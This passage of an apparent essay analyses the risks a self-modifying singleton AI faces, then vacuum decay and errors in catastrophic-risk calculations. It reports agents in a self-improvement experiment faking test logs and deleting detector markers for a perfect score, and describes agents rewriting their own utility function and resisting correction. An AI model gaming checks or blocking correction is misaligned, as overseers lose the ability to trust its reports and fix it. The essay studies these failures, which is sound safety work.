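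Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must pass up changes it can't prove are improvements, but says this shouldn't worry us, since without a proof "humans cannot do much either". His claim seems too strong, because people improve software by testing it. Fallenstein and Soares also argue that a Gödel machine runs into the Löbian obstacle. It can't rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, and if they are, it could "prove" that any action was justified, including, by luck, the best one. So it can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on as it is.

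Proof-based designs may become more practical as AI gets better at proving things. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that self-modifying systems should attach a proof to each change, citing progress in verification and language models. Better provers would shorten the search for proofs, but the machine would still depend on its axioms.

### Tests in place of proofs

A singleton could instead let an automatic test accept or reject each change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such test can be perfect if it must always reach a decision and the proposed changes can be any program. For any test, somebody could write a program that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. Making the test random or keeping it secret doesn't make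 a perfect test possible. The theorem doesn't cover tests that consult a human, but a singleton may have nobody to consult who understands the change.

Such a contrary program is unlikely to arise by accident. Another of their results is more worrying because it doesn't depend on a contrived program. Suppose a program would answer all 100 of its tasks correctly but takes longer than the test allows, so it scores 0. Each update makes it answer one task quickly and another wrongly, and is accepted because the score rises. After 50 updates, the score has risen from 0 to 50, but the number of tasks the program would eventually get right has fallen from 100 to 50. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss here. But if a change to a singleton took a thousand years to do harm, the longer test would also have to last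 a thousand years, unless the singleton could simulate the harm reliably.

### Which agents keep their goals

A system that could perfectly predict the effects of modifying itself might still choose a change that destroyed its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an AI that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, with one that always gives the maximum score. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates future outcomes.

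A "hedonistic" agent scores future events by whatever utility function it will have at the time. It uses the bug to change that function, and then only has to stop anyone from changing it back. An "ignorant" agent plans as if self-modification would not affect its later behaviour, so it has no reason to avoid the change and may make it by accident. A "realistic" agent refuses because it foresees that the change would make it stop trying to win, and it scores that future by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only to realistic agents. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had earlier reached a similar result for agents that judge changes by their present utility function.

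A singleton's designers would therefore have good reason to make it realistic. The theorem assumes, however, that the agent always chooses the best action according to its beliefs. It shows that a realistic agent wouldn't want to corrupt its goals, but not that it would never do so by mistake. Everitt and colleagues also count accidents as self-modification, such as a Mars rover running into a rock and damaging its computer.

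### Mistakes a realistic agent can make

The simplest mistake is a bad forecast. Suppose a singleton saves energy by deleting records it hasn't used for ten thousand years, and one of them turns out to explain how to survive a rare kind of solar storm. The singleton had the right goals and evaluated the change by them, but it was wrong about the consequences.

If a system replaces its model of the world, or ontology, its goals may also stop being well defined, because they may refer to things in the old model (de Blanc, 2011, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*). De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis and argues that the agent must resolve it before it can plan.

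A singleton might have the goal of preventing deaths and a model of the world in which people are living bodies. If it then adopts a better model, in which a person is a pattern of information that a computer can store, it has to decide whether destroying a body counts as a death when a stored copy remains. Testing each answer against past cases wouldn't help, because no past case involved a stored copy and so both answers fit them all. If the singleton picks the wrong answer, it may kill everyone it governs while believing that it has protected them. Keeping the old model would avoid the question but leave the singleton with a less accurate model of the mind.

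The hardest mistakes to correct are those that damage the means of correction. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) argues that something must stay fixed through any modification for the result to count as a modified version of the same system. Perrier represents an update and the test for sameness as mathematical operations, and asks whether their order matters. If testing and then updating gives the same result as updating and then testing, the update has left the test's distinctions intact. If the results differ, the update may have altered the standard by which the system would judge it. The argument is abstract, drawing on the philosopher Jacques Derrida as well as algebra, but the danger is practical. For example, an update that wrongly teaches a singleton to regard its backups as corrupt might lead it to erase them in the belief that this was good maintenance.

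### The arithmetic of repeated change

The risks of repeated changes add up as yearly hazards do. If each change independently has a probability p of a fatal error, the chance of surviving n changes is about exp(−np). At a risk of one in a million per change, a singleton has about a 37% chance of surviving a million changes. A 99% chance would require a risk of about one in 100 million per change.

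The superintelligence could also try to make errors survivable. It could restore an earlier version after a bad change (rollback), or apply each change to a small part of the system first and extend it only if nothing goes wrong (staged rollout). If these safeguards miss a fraction m of the errors that would otherwise be fatal, the chance of survival becomes exp(−npm). The table keeps p at one in a million and assumes, for illustration, that rollback misses 1% of such errors and that staged rollout catches 90% of the ones rollback misses.

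| Safeguards | Errors missed | Survival after a million changes | Survival after a billion changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37% | effectively 0 |
| Rollback | 1% | 99% | 0.005% |
| Rollback and staged rollout | 0.1% | 99.9% | 37% |

These large improvements depend on the two safeguards missing different errors. If staged rollout caught only half of the errors that rollback missed, the chance of surviving a billion changes would be 0.7%.

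A singleton that can roll back to an earlier version of its mind can reverse obvious failures, but it will miss a harmful change that the new version regards as an improvement. Rollback also can't undo what the new version has already done to the outside world, such as burning off the Earth's atmosphere.

Staged rollout misses faults that develop slowly or appear only at full scale. It also takes time. If each change had to run at one site for a year before the next could begin, a million changes would take at least a million years. A singleton with no rivals might be able to wait that long.

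A singleton could also keep a frozen earlier version of itself running to inspect changes, with the power to reverse them. This helps most against gradual value drift. Suppose each change raises the weight the system gives to one of its goals by 0.1%, and its tests allow a difference of up to 0.5%. If the tests compare each version only with the one before, every change will pass, but after a thousand changes the weight will be 2.7 times the original. The fifth change would fail a comparison with the frozen version. The resets proposed in *AGI and Lock-in* also rely on a fixed reference point.

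But the frozen version would share any faults the singleton had from the start. It would also be less capable than the systems it inspected, so by the Vingean principle it couldn't follow their plans in detail. It might not understand their concepts either. In the example of the stored minds, it could tell that the new version defined death differently but not know which definition was right.

The risk per change need not stay constant. If each improvement made the singleton better at judging the next one, the risk might halve each time, from 1% for the first change to 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on. The singleton would then have a 98% chance of surviving an unlimited number of changes. But greater complexity could instead increase the risk with each change, and even if the risk fell, the least capable version would have to make the first and most dangerous changes.

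### Experiments with self-improving AI

In recent experiments, researchers have dropped Schmidhuber's demand for proof. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues built a programming agent that edited its own code and tested the result on programming tasks. The agent changed only the software around its language model, such as its tools for editing files. The system kept an archive of earlier agents and could build new ones from any of them. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks it solved had risen from 20% to 50% on the SWE-bench benchmark and from 14% to 31% on the Polyglot benchmark. A version that always built on its latest agent did worse, so keeping old versions helped progress as well as safety.

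Some agents also cheated by reporting tests they had not run and faking logs of the results. The researchers asked the system to fix this and scored it with a detector that relied on special markers in the logs. One agent removed the markers, which gave it a perfect score without solving the problem. The researchers discovered this because they had run everything in an isolated environment and could trace each change. A singleton that disabled its own fault detector in this way could rely only on its remaining detectors.

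Zhang's agents changed their code, but an agent can also change through what it remembers. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shuai Shao and colleagues found that, without anyone intending it, language-model agents could become less safe as they accumulated memories of past tasks, and could introduce security flaws into tools they made and reused.

One remedy is to evaluate the agent with a test it cannot alter. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own code for proving theorems in Lean. The final score does not depend on what an agent reports about its success. A fixed program, outside the part that agents can change, rechecks every proof and rejects commands that could swap in an easier theorem. This works well because a computer can check a proof. A fixed test of whether a planetary government had become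 wiser would be much harder to build, and a singleton with full control of its hardware could alter the test anyway.

### Stopping self-modification

A singleton could avoid these risks by never changing itself again, but it would then keep its existing faults. A repair makes sense only if it is less likely to be fatal than the fault would be over the rest of the singleton's life. A fault with a one-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying the singleton has a 63% chance of doing so within a billion years, so a repair with a one-in-a-million risk is clearly worthwhile. If the fault's annual chance were instead one in a billion billion, the same repair would be a thousand times more dangerous than leaving the fault alone for those billion years.

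By this reasoning, a cautious singleton would rarely change itself, and then mainly to remove dangers. Its lack of rivals would help, because it could turn down an upgrade that only made it faster, whereas a system with rivals might have to accept the upgrade or fall behind. The singleton might still want more speed or intelligence for safety, for example to spot a threat it would otherwise miss.

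The singleton probably couldn't stop changing altogether. Hardware wears out, and the replacements may differ from the originals. A system that learns also changes, as Shao and colleagues' agents did, and one that stopped learning would respond to new conditions with old knowledge. The singleton could compromise by permanently locking its goals, its tests and the machinery for restoring backups, while allowing changes to everything else. It would first need great confidence in the locked parts, because it could no longer repair them.

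## Vacuum decay and other hazards of physics experiments

A singleton that never changed itself again could still destroy itself through an experiment on the world around it. The worst accident of this kind that physicists have described is vacuum decay, a change in empty space that could begin in a region smaller than a proton. Most accidents are local hazards, which destroy only the place or unit where they start, but vacuum decay is a spreading hazard that, wherever it started, would reach nearly everything, including every backup.

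### Why small bubbles collapse and large ones grow

Physicists describe the world in terms of fields, which have a value at every point in space, as temperature does in a room. Particles are disturbances in these fields. In a vacuum, which contains no particles, most fields have a value of zero, but the Higgs field has the same non-zero value throughout the known universe. Electrons, quarks and several other particles get their mass from the Higgs field. If its value changed, their masses would change, and so would all of chemistry.

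The energy of empty space depends on the value of the Higgs field. At the field's present value, this energy is at a low point, like a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside. There may be a deeper valley beyond the ridge, at a much larger value of the field. If so, our vacuum is metastable, meaning it is stable against small disturbances but is not the lowest-energy state. A field can occasionally get past such a ridge without enough energy to climb over it, through a quantum process called tunnelling.

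The change would start in a small bubble. *Destroying the universe*, a 2026 essay about whether anyone could cause vacuum decay deliberately, compares this to opening a fizzy drink. The dissolved carbon dioxide is more stable as a gas, but a gas bubble needs a surface, and making a surface costs energy. If a bubble of the new vacuum has radius R and a thin wall, its energy is

E(R) = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

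where σ is the energy cost of each unit of wall area and ε is the energy released by each unit of volume. In a small bubble the wall matters more, so the bubble lowers its energy by shrinking, and it disappears. Once R exceeds 2σ/ε, the bubble lowers its energy by growing. To reach that size it has to get past an energy barrier of 16πσ³/(3ε²), so doubling the cost of the wall makes the barrier eight times as high.

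The released energy would accelerate the wall of a growing bubble to nearly the speed of light. People in its path would have little warning, because light from the bubble would arrive only just before the wall. In 1980, the physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia calculated that the inside of the bubble would probably collapse under its own gravity. Without this result, they wrote, one might have hoped that the new vacuum would eventually contain "structures capable of knowing joy".

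### How likely it is that our vacuum is metastable

The Standard Model, the accepted theory of all known particles and every force except gravity, can predict the energy of the Higgs field at field values far beyond the reach of any experiment. At large field values h, the energy is roughly λh⁴/4, where λ measures how strongly the field interacts with itself. λ changes with energy, and the top quark, the heaviest known particle, lowers it. If λ becomes negative, the field has a state with lower energy than its present one.

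With the best current measurements, λ becomes negative somewhere between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² GeV. (A GeV is roughly the energy in a proton's mass. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, or LHC, reach about 14,000 GeV.) But a slightly lighter top quark would leave λ positive. Baer and Barger (2026), in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, a review from November, put the upper limit on the top quark's mass for complete stability at 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. The measurements they compare with this limit are about 1 to 2.6 standard deviations away from it. Hiller, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond*, found margins from 0.7 to 5.1. The table shows some of these comparisons, the first two based on Baer and Barger's limit and the rest from Hiller and colleagues.

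| Top-quark mass (GeV) | Limit for stability (GeV) | Standard deviations from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 172.1 ± 0.6, from production rates | 171.53 ± 0.42 | 0.8 |
| 172.81 ± 0.26, from a combined fit to many results | 171.53 ± 0.42 | 2.6 |
| 172.4 ± 0.7, an earlier average from production rates | 171.10 | 1.9 |
| 172.57 ± 0.29, from the debris of decays | 171.10 | 5.1 |
| 170.5 ± 0.8, from the CMS experiment | 169.31 | 1.5 |

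The margins differ partly because physicists measure the top quark's mass in different ways. They can infer it from how often collisions produce top quarks, which gives a well-defined mass but a large uncertainty. They can also reconstruct it from the debris of top quark decays, which is more precise but measures a setting in a simulation program. According to Baer and Barger, studies have found that this setting differs from theoretically defined masses by 0.35 to 0.9 GeV. A difference of 0.9 GeV in the right direction would remove more than half of the gap that gives the figure of 5.1.

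The limits differ too. Baer and Barger took theirs from a 2013 paper, while Hiller and colleagues recalculated it with newer measurements. *A Casimir turning point as the beginning of a small flat universe* (2026) gives 171.09 GeV, almost the same as Hiller and colleagues' value. Their margins also count only the uncertainty in the measured quantity. If the comparison in the table's second row ignored the uncertainty in the limit, its margin would rise from 2.6 to 4.9.

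The limit also depends on the strength of the force that binds quarks together. CMS, one of the LHC's experiments, measured this strength and the top-quark mass from the same data and found low values for both. The weaker force lowers the limit to 169.31 GeV, so the top-quark mass it measured, 170.5 GeV, is on the metastable side. Without this adjustment, that mass would be on the stable side of Baer and Barger's limit.

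The Standard Model therefore favours metastability, though current data cannot rule out stability, as *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) also says. Hiller and colleagues estimate that measurements two to three times more precise would be enough to decide, and a future collider for electrons and their antiparticles could provide them. Those measurements would settle only what the Standard Model predicts. All these calculations assume that the theory holds at energies at least a million times higher than anyone has tested, and an undiscovered particle could make the vacuum stable. *Global analysis of a minimally extended scotogenic model* (2026) adds a new field partly to make the vacuum stable.

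Even a metastable vacuum would last an extremely long time if nobody disturbed it. In 2018 the physicists Anders Andreassen, William Frost and Matthew Schwartz calculated a lifetime of about 10¹³⁹ years, with 95% confidence that it is more than 10⁵⁸ years. If the lifetime were 10⁵⁸ years, the chance of natural decay within a billion years would be about 1 in 10⁴⁹. The risk that a singleton would trigger the decay is therefore a much greater concern than natural decay.

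### Why a small amount of energy is not enough

Triggering vacuum decay would take surprisingly little energy. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates a minimum of about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram sack one metre, if the top of the ridge is at 10¹⁰ GeV. But all of that energy would have to go into the Higgs field in a region billions of times smaller than a proton. The field there would have to be past the ridge, and the region would have to be wide enough to grow. To meet both conditions, about 1,000 Higgs particles would have to overlap and act as one smooth wave.

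Two colliding particles might have the necessary energy, but they would almost never turn it into such an orderly state. Strumia estimates that the probability falls exponentially with the number of Higgs particles needed. For 1,000 particles, it is on the order of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. Giving each Higgs particle more energy does not reduce the number needed.

Strumia considers two ways this suppression might fail. In a model where the bubble's wall is thin, a collision at the energy most likely to trigger decay reduces the exponent to 16% of its value for spontaneous decay, so the suppression would be only about e⁻¹⁶⁰. He argues that the Higgs field would form a thick-walled bubble and that almost none of this reduction would apply, but he had to assume simple bubble shapes to show it. The other possibility, called "Higgsplosion", comes from calculations in which the chance of producing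 many Higgs particles grows enormously with their number. Those calculations become unreliable at about the number that matters, and a later calculation designed for that range found that the exponential suppression remains.

Colliding many particles to make a hot fireball would not trigger vacuum decay either, because heat adds a barrier of its own that keeps the decay exponentially slow at every temperature. Very dense matter would also resist the decay, according to *Destroying the universe*. Matter gets its mass from the Higgs field, so a stronger field would make the matter heavier. That would take energy, which would help keep the field at its current value.

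Strumia leaves open two routes to vacuum decay, both using many particles in a carefully controlled arrangement. In one, which he added in a 2026 update, converging beams build up the Higgs field gradually, much as a laser builds up light. His approximate calculation suggests that sufficiently intense beams could trigger it, but the answer depends on details he could only estimate, and he says it needs a full computation. In the other, a huge number of colliders produce Higgs particles that reach one point at the same moment. These particles would decay after travelling less than a thousandth of a millimetre, and quantum mechanics limits how densely anyone can pack the beams that make them. Strumia calls such schemes "futuristic and unrealistic speculations".

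He also describes why somebody might want to try. Most particles would become extremely heavy inside the bubble, so a hot enough gas around it would push back on its wall and might hold it in place. In one of his examples, a bubble still smaller than a proton releases about 10²⁸ joules, enough to meet humanity's present energy needs for more than ten million years. Containing the bubble for longer would soon take more energy than it had released, so its operator would have to dispose of it, perhaps behind the horizon of a black hole.

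Strumia presents this as wild speculation. But a singleton that was short of other energy might see it as an engineering problem, and the margin for error would be tiny. It would have to balance the pressure on a bubble that light can cross in less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a second. Before making any of the new vacuum, it would also need to know how much energy the vacuum releases. Strumia thinks it could in principle learn this from safe experiments with few particles. If the new vacuum were deep enough, nothing could control the bubble.

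### The dispute over small black holes

Bubbles in a fizzy drink usually form on the sides of the bottle, because the surface or a flaw in it already provides part of the bubble's boundary. Burda, Gregory and Moss argued in *Gravity and the stability of the Higgs vacuum* (2015) that a very small black hole could make vacuum decay more likely in a similar way. Black holes slowly evaporate by giving off heat, called Hawking radiation, and become hotter as they shrink.

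The outcome therefore depends on whether a black hole triggers decay before it evaporates. According to *Higgs Cosmology and Dark Matter* (2018), decay comes first when the black hole's mass is between 10⁵ and 10⁹ times the Planck mass, or about two grams to 22 kilograms. A heavier black hole would eventually shrink into this range, so if the calculation is right and our vacuum is metastable, no black hole can ever have evaporated in our part of the universe.

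Three recent papers reach the opposite conclusion by different methods. Much of the earlier work treated the black hole as surrounded by radiation as hot as itself. Rossi (2025), in *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse*, modelled one formed by a star collapsing in otherwise empty space. He found that black holes speed up decay only slightly. The effect is greatest at a certain mass and disappears for the smallest holes, which the earlier work had considered the most dangerous.

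Geller and Telem (2026), in *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay*, give a physical reason why even a very hot black hole might fail to trigger vacuum decay. The black hole can throw out a bubble that seems to be moving fast enough to get over the energy barrier, but the bubble quickly loses energy as radiation and slows down. It can then grow only by tunnelling. In some cases decay is somewhat more likely than in empty space, but it is always exponentially suppressed. They note that they have not ruled out other ways of producing bubbles.

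Gazizov, Gorbunov and Levkov (2026), in *False vacuum decay around black holes*, solved the equations numerically for a simple field. They write the probability of decay as e⁻ᶠ, where F is about 91/g² in empty space and g is a small number that sets how strongly the field interacts with itself. Near a black hole of the most effective size, F drops to 48/g². For still smaller holes it rises again, to between 52/g² and 65/g². If g² were 0.1, the most effective black hole would raise the probability from about 1 in 10³⁹⁵ to 1 in 10²⁰⁸, which is still negligible. The probability stays this low because the radiation from a tiny black hole spreads out and weakens before it can heat a region large enough for a bubble.

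The case against black holes triggering vacuum decay now looks stronger because it accounts for real black holes being much hotter than the space around them. It isn't conclusive. None of the three papers used the actual Higgs field, and Gazizov and colleagues only infer that their result carries over to it. All three also assume perfectly spherical bubbles and neglect the bubble's own gravity, which *Higgs Cosmology and Dark Matter* includes. Geller and Telem, like Gazizov and colleagues, justify neglecting it by arguing that the bubble has much less energy than the black hole. *Vacuum Decay and Baryogenesis Associated with Primordial Black Holes at Finite Temperature* (September 2026) still treats black holes as possible triggers in the hot early universe.

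Making such a black hole would also be very difficult. *Destroying the universe* estimates that, with existing methods, a machine would have to be almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way to accelerate particles to the energy at which two of them might form a black hole by colliding. Even then, the black hole might be too light to behave as these calculations assume.

### What cosmic rays have already tested

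The main reason to think particle colliders are safe is that similar collisions have happened in nature for billions of years. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, other planets and stars. If the most energetic one ever detected hit a stationary proton, the collision would be about 50 times as energetic as those at the LHC. If n collisions of some kind have happened without causing a disaster, the chance of disaster in each one is probably below 3/n, by the 3/n rule for clean test records.

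Physicists have used this argument for two other hazards. One is strange matter, a hypothetical substance made of up, down and strange quarks. If it were more stable than ordinary matter and had the right electric charge, a small lump could absorb and convert nearby atomic nuclei until it had consumed the Earth. In 2000, Robert Jaffe and colleagues examined whether a collider at Brookhaven in New York could cause this. They pointed out that the Moon has survived billions of years of being hit by heavy cosmic rays.

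The other hazard is a microscopic black hole. In some theories with extra dimensions, the LHC could make these, and almost all physicists expect that they would evaporate at once. If they did not, those made by cosmic rays would mostly pass through the Earth, so the Earth's survival would be little evidence that collider-made ones are safe. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars in 2008. These stars are dense enough to stop such black holes, which would then have destroyed them, yet astronomers observe many very old stars of both kinds. Strange matter or a collider black hole could destroy a singleton confined to one planet, but a singleton spread across many star systems would lose only part of its domain.

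The argument needs more care with vacuum decay, because nobody would survive to observe it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom dealt with this problem in 2005 by considering when the Earth formed. If disasters that wipe out planets were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe, before a disaster could reach them. The Earth formed fairly late, so they concluded that such disasters happen less than once in a billion years at any given place.

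Cosmic rays can also collide with each other, at energies that may reach the range where λ becomes negative. Strumia argues that most of these collisions happen close to the small objects that accelerate the particles, such as highly magnetised neutron stars. In that case, up to 10⁶⁰ times as many collisions could have happened as earlier safety reports assumed. He puts the total at less than e¹⁶⁰. With a suppression of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the expected number of decays is still practically zero. But if the thin-wall reduction did apply to the Higgs field, the suppression and the number of collisions would roughly cancel, so his theoretical reassurance depends heavily on his argument that the reduction does not apply.

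Even so, cosmic-ray collisions involve only two particles, or very occasionally three. By Strumia's most optimistic estimate, each additional particle makes a collision at 10¹⁰ GeV about 10⁴⁵ times rarer, so cosmic rays can never have produced one with a thousand particles. They show that ordinary colliders are safe, and will be for several more generations, but they don't show that it would be safe to bring a thousand Higgs particles together in step. Technology can create conditions that nature does not. For example, laboratories have cooled atoms to less than a billionth of a degree above absolute zero, while even the space between galaxies is almost three degrees above it.

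The heat of the early universe also offers only limited reassurance. *Destroying the universe* notes that physicists generally believe the universe was once extremely hot, but have direct evidence only for temperatures far below those relevant to the Higgs field. Even extreme heat would not have tested the orderly arrangement, because a hot gas is disordered.

### Two attempts at a probability

In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked physicists how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable. Of the 105 researchers they identified as suitable, 20 replied. The average answer was 45.6%, but the replies fell into three groups. Seven physicists gave between 70% and 95%, mostly because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Another seven gave 10% or less, and many of them doubted that the theory holds at the high energies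 involved. The remaining six chose 50%, often to say that nobody can know.

The survey also asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably cause decay if our vacuum is metastable. Eleven of the 20 respondents said there was no chance, while five gave a probability of 90% or more. Four of the eleven argued that if decay could be induced, it would already have happened naturally. This is a weak argument against engineered collisions of many particles, because such collisions have probably never occurred. Those who gave high answers reasoned that a civilisation with unlimited technology could do anything physics allows. This argument is also weak, because physics might allow the final state without allowing any practical way to prepare it.

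The paper reports an average of 18.8% for this question, which seems to be a mistake. It also mentions five answers of at least 90%, one of 50% and one of 10%. Even if the other 13 respondents had all answered zero, the average would be at least 25.5%. No average would describe these answers well, because 16 of the 20 were either zero or at least 90%.

Stone and colleagues do not claim that the replies represent physicists in general. Some who declined worried that journalists would use the results to suggest that current experiments are dangerous, and Stone and colleagues speculate that the same worry led some participants to give low answers. The word "reliably" also matters, because an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everything would not "reliably" cause decay but would still be a serious risk for a singleton that ran it often.

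*Destroying the universe* breaks the question into steps. Its author gives a 90% chance that measurements really do point to metastability within the Standard Model, and an 80% chance that this conclusion survives any new physics at higher energies. Together these make about 70%. If the Higgs vacuum is metastable, the author sees a 10% chance that an advanced civilisation could create the necessary wave of Higgs particles. There is also a 20% chance that small black holes trigger decay, and a 30% chance that such a civilisation could make them if so. The total for the Higgs field is

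0.7 × (0.10 + 0.20 × 0.30) ≈ 0.11

which the essay rounds to 10%.

The other part of the estimate comes from quantum gravity, the still unknown theory that would unite gravity with quantum mechanics. String theory, one candidate, seems to allow a vast number of different vacuums, nearly all of them metastable. The author puts the chance that ours is metastable in this way at 80% and guesses that a civilisation could trigger the decay with probability 20%, which gives 16%. If the two parts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

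1 − (0.90 × 0.84) ≈ 0.24

or about 25%.

The larger part of the estimate therefore has the weaker basis. The author does not know what it would take to trigger a quantum-gravity decay and has found no detailed study of it. If the guess of 20% were 2%, the overall estimate would fall to about 11%. The black-hole route matters less, since cutting its probability from 20% to 5% would reduce the total by only about three percentage points. The essay does not discuss the converging beams in Strumia's update, which could raise the figure for the Higgs wave if a full calculation confirmed them.

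The author concludes that space colonisation should not be a free-for-all, because one advanced civilisation might be able to destroy most of what the others had built, except settlements that could outrun the bubble. But the 25% is the chance that a civilisation with a galaxy's resources could cause decay if it tried. The author thinks a civilisation with only the solar system's resources would be very unlikely to succeed.

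A singleton should be much less likely to trigger vacuum decay by accident, because an orderly wave of a thousand Higgs particles is very unlikely to arise by chance. If the calculated suppression is right, even a trillion high-energy collisions a year for a billion years would add practically no risk. The calculation would have to be very wrong for ordinary collisions to be dangerous. Even an exponent of 100 instead of 1,000 would leave a chance of only about 1 in 10⁴³ per collision, although an exponent of 10 would make it 1 in 22,000. Experiments that deliberately coordinate many Higgs particles, perhaps to study the field or extract energy from it, are more dangerous because the suppression weakens as the singleton's control over the particles improves.

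## When the risk calculation is wrong, and what greater intelligence changes

The calculated chance that two colliding particles would trigger vacuum decay, about 1 in 10⁴³⁴, is far smaller than the chance that somebody made a mistake in calculating it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that takes such mistakes into account. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

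P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X | A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it does, the reader thinks a catastrophe unlikely, and puts that at one in a thousand too. The total is

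(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so the total would still be about one in a million if the report had said 1 in 10⁴³⁴.

The chance of a flaw assumed in this example may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physics may be more reliable, but many flawed papers are never retracted. The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is little more than a guess. A flaw could also mean the true risk is lower than reported, but this makes little difference when the reported risk is already almost zero.

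A flaw in the safety argument for one experiment adds at most P(not A) to the total risk, or one in a thousand here, no matter how often a singleton repeats the experiment. But each new kind of experiment needs a new argument, which may have its own flaw. If these flaws were unrelated and each gave a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a singleton that tried ten million new kinds of experiment would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving.

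### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. An astronomer who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth starts with a theory of gravity. She builds a model by choosing which bodies to include and entering their positions, speeds and masses, and then she calculates the orbits. If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculation is correct, then

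P(A) = P(T) P(M | T) P(C)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's theory of gravity is not exactly right, but it is good enough for many orbits.

Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, and Ord and colleagues think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk assessments. Longer arguments have more places for errors. One influential study of whether the Brookhaven collider could make dangerous strange matter took about thirty steps to show that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times that figure.

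Their example of a theory error is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Kelvin worked from the rate at which the Earth loses heat, but nobody had yet discovered radioactive decay, which also heats the planet from within. The Earth is actually about 4.5 billion years old.

### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, considered whether a bomb could set fire to the air. They mainly worried that nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release enough energy to make the nitrogen around them fuse too. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued against this in August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out.

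Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, nuclei reacted whenever they touched, and all the energy stayed where the reaction had produced it. Even so, energy losses exceeded the energy produced at every temperature. The margin was uncomfortably small at extremely high temperatures, but reaching those would take far bigger bombs than anyone was considering, and a further kind of energy loss would then stop the reaction.

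These assumptions protected the argument against errors in quantities the physicists knew were uncertain, but not against a process nobody had thought of. The physicists acknowledged a remote chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1979, researchers at the Livermore laboratory also calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction.

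*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) examines a figure attributed to Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent found no basis for such a figure in the 1946 report. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, suggested that Compton had made it up, and thought it far too large. Three in a million would be a reasonable allowance for an undiscovered flaw, but there is no evidence that Compton arrived at it that way.

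### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Ord and colleagues use the test as their main example of a model error. They follow the usual explanation that the designers neglected reactions in lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel.

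This explanation appears to be false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern simulations at Los Alamos show lithium-7 adding little to the yield. Colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own programs. The designers did know little about lithium-7. In the months after the test, the estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold. That gap in their knowledge made the explanation so plausible that even internal Los Alamos documents repeated it. Bates and Chadwick suspect another fault, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave at extreme pressures, but they think the real reason may never be fully known.

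The high yield was also less surprising than the story suggests. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that the scientists running the test had asked the designers for an upper limit as well as a best estimate. Eleven days before the explosion, the designers sent a figure that allowed for 15 megatons. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already ordered safety distances for an even larger explosion, and Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

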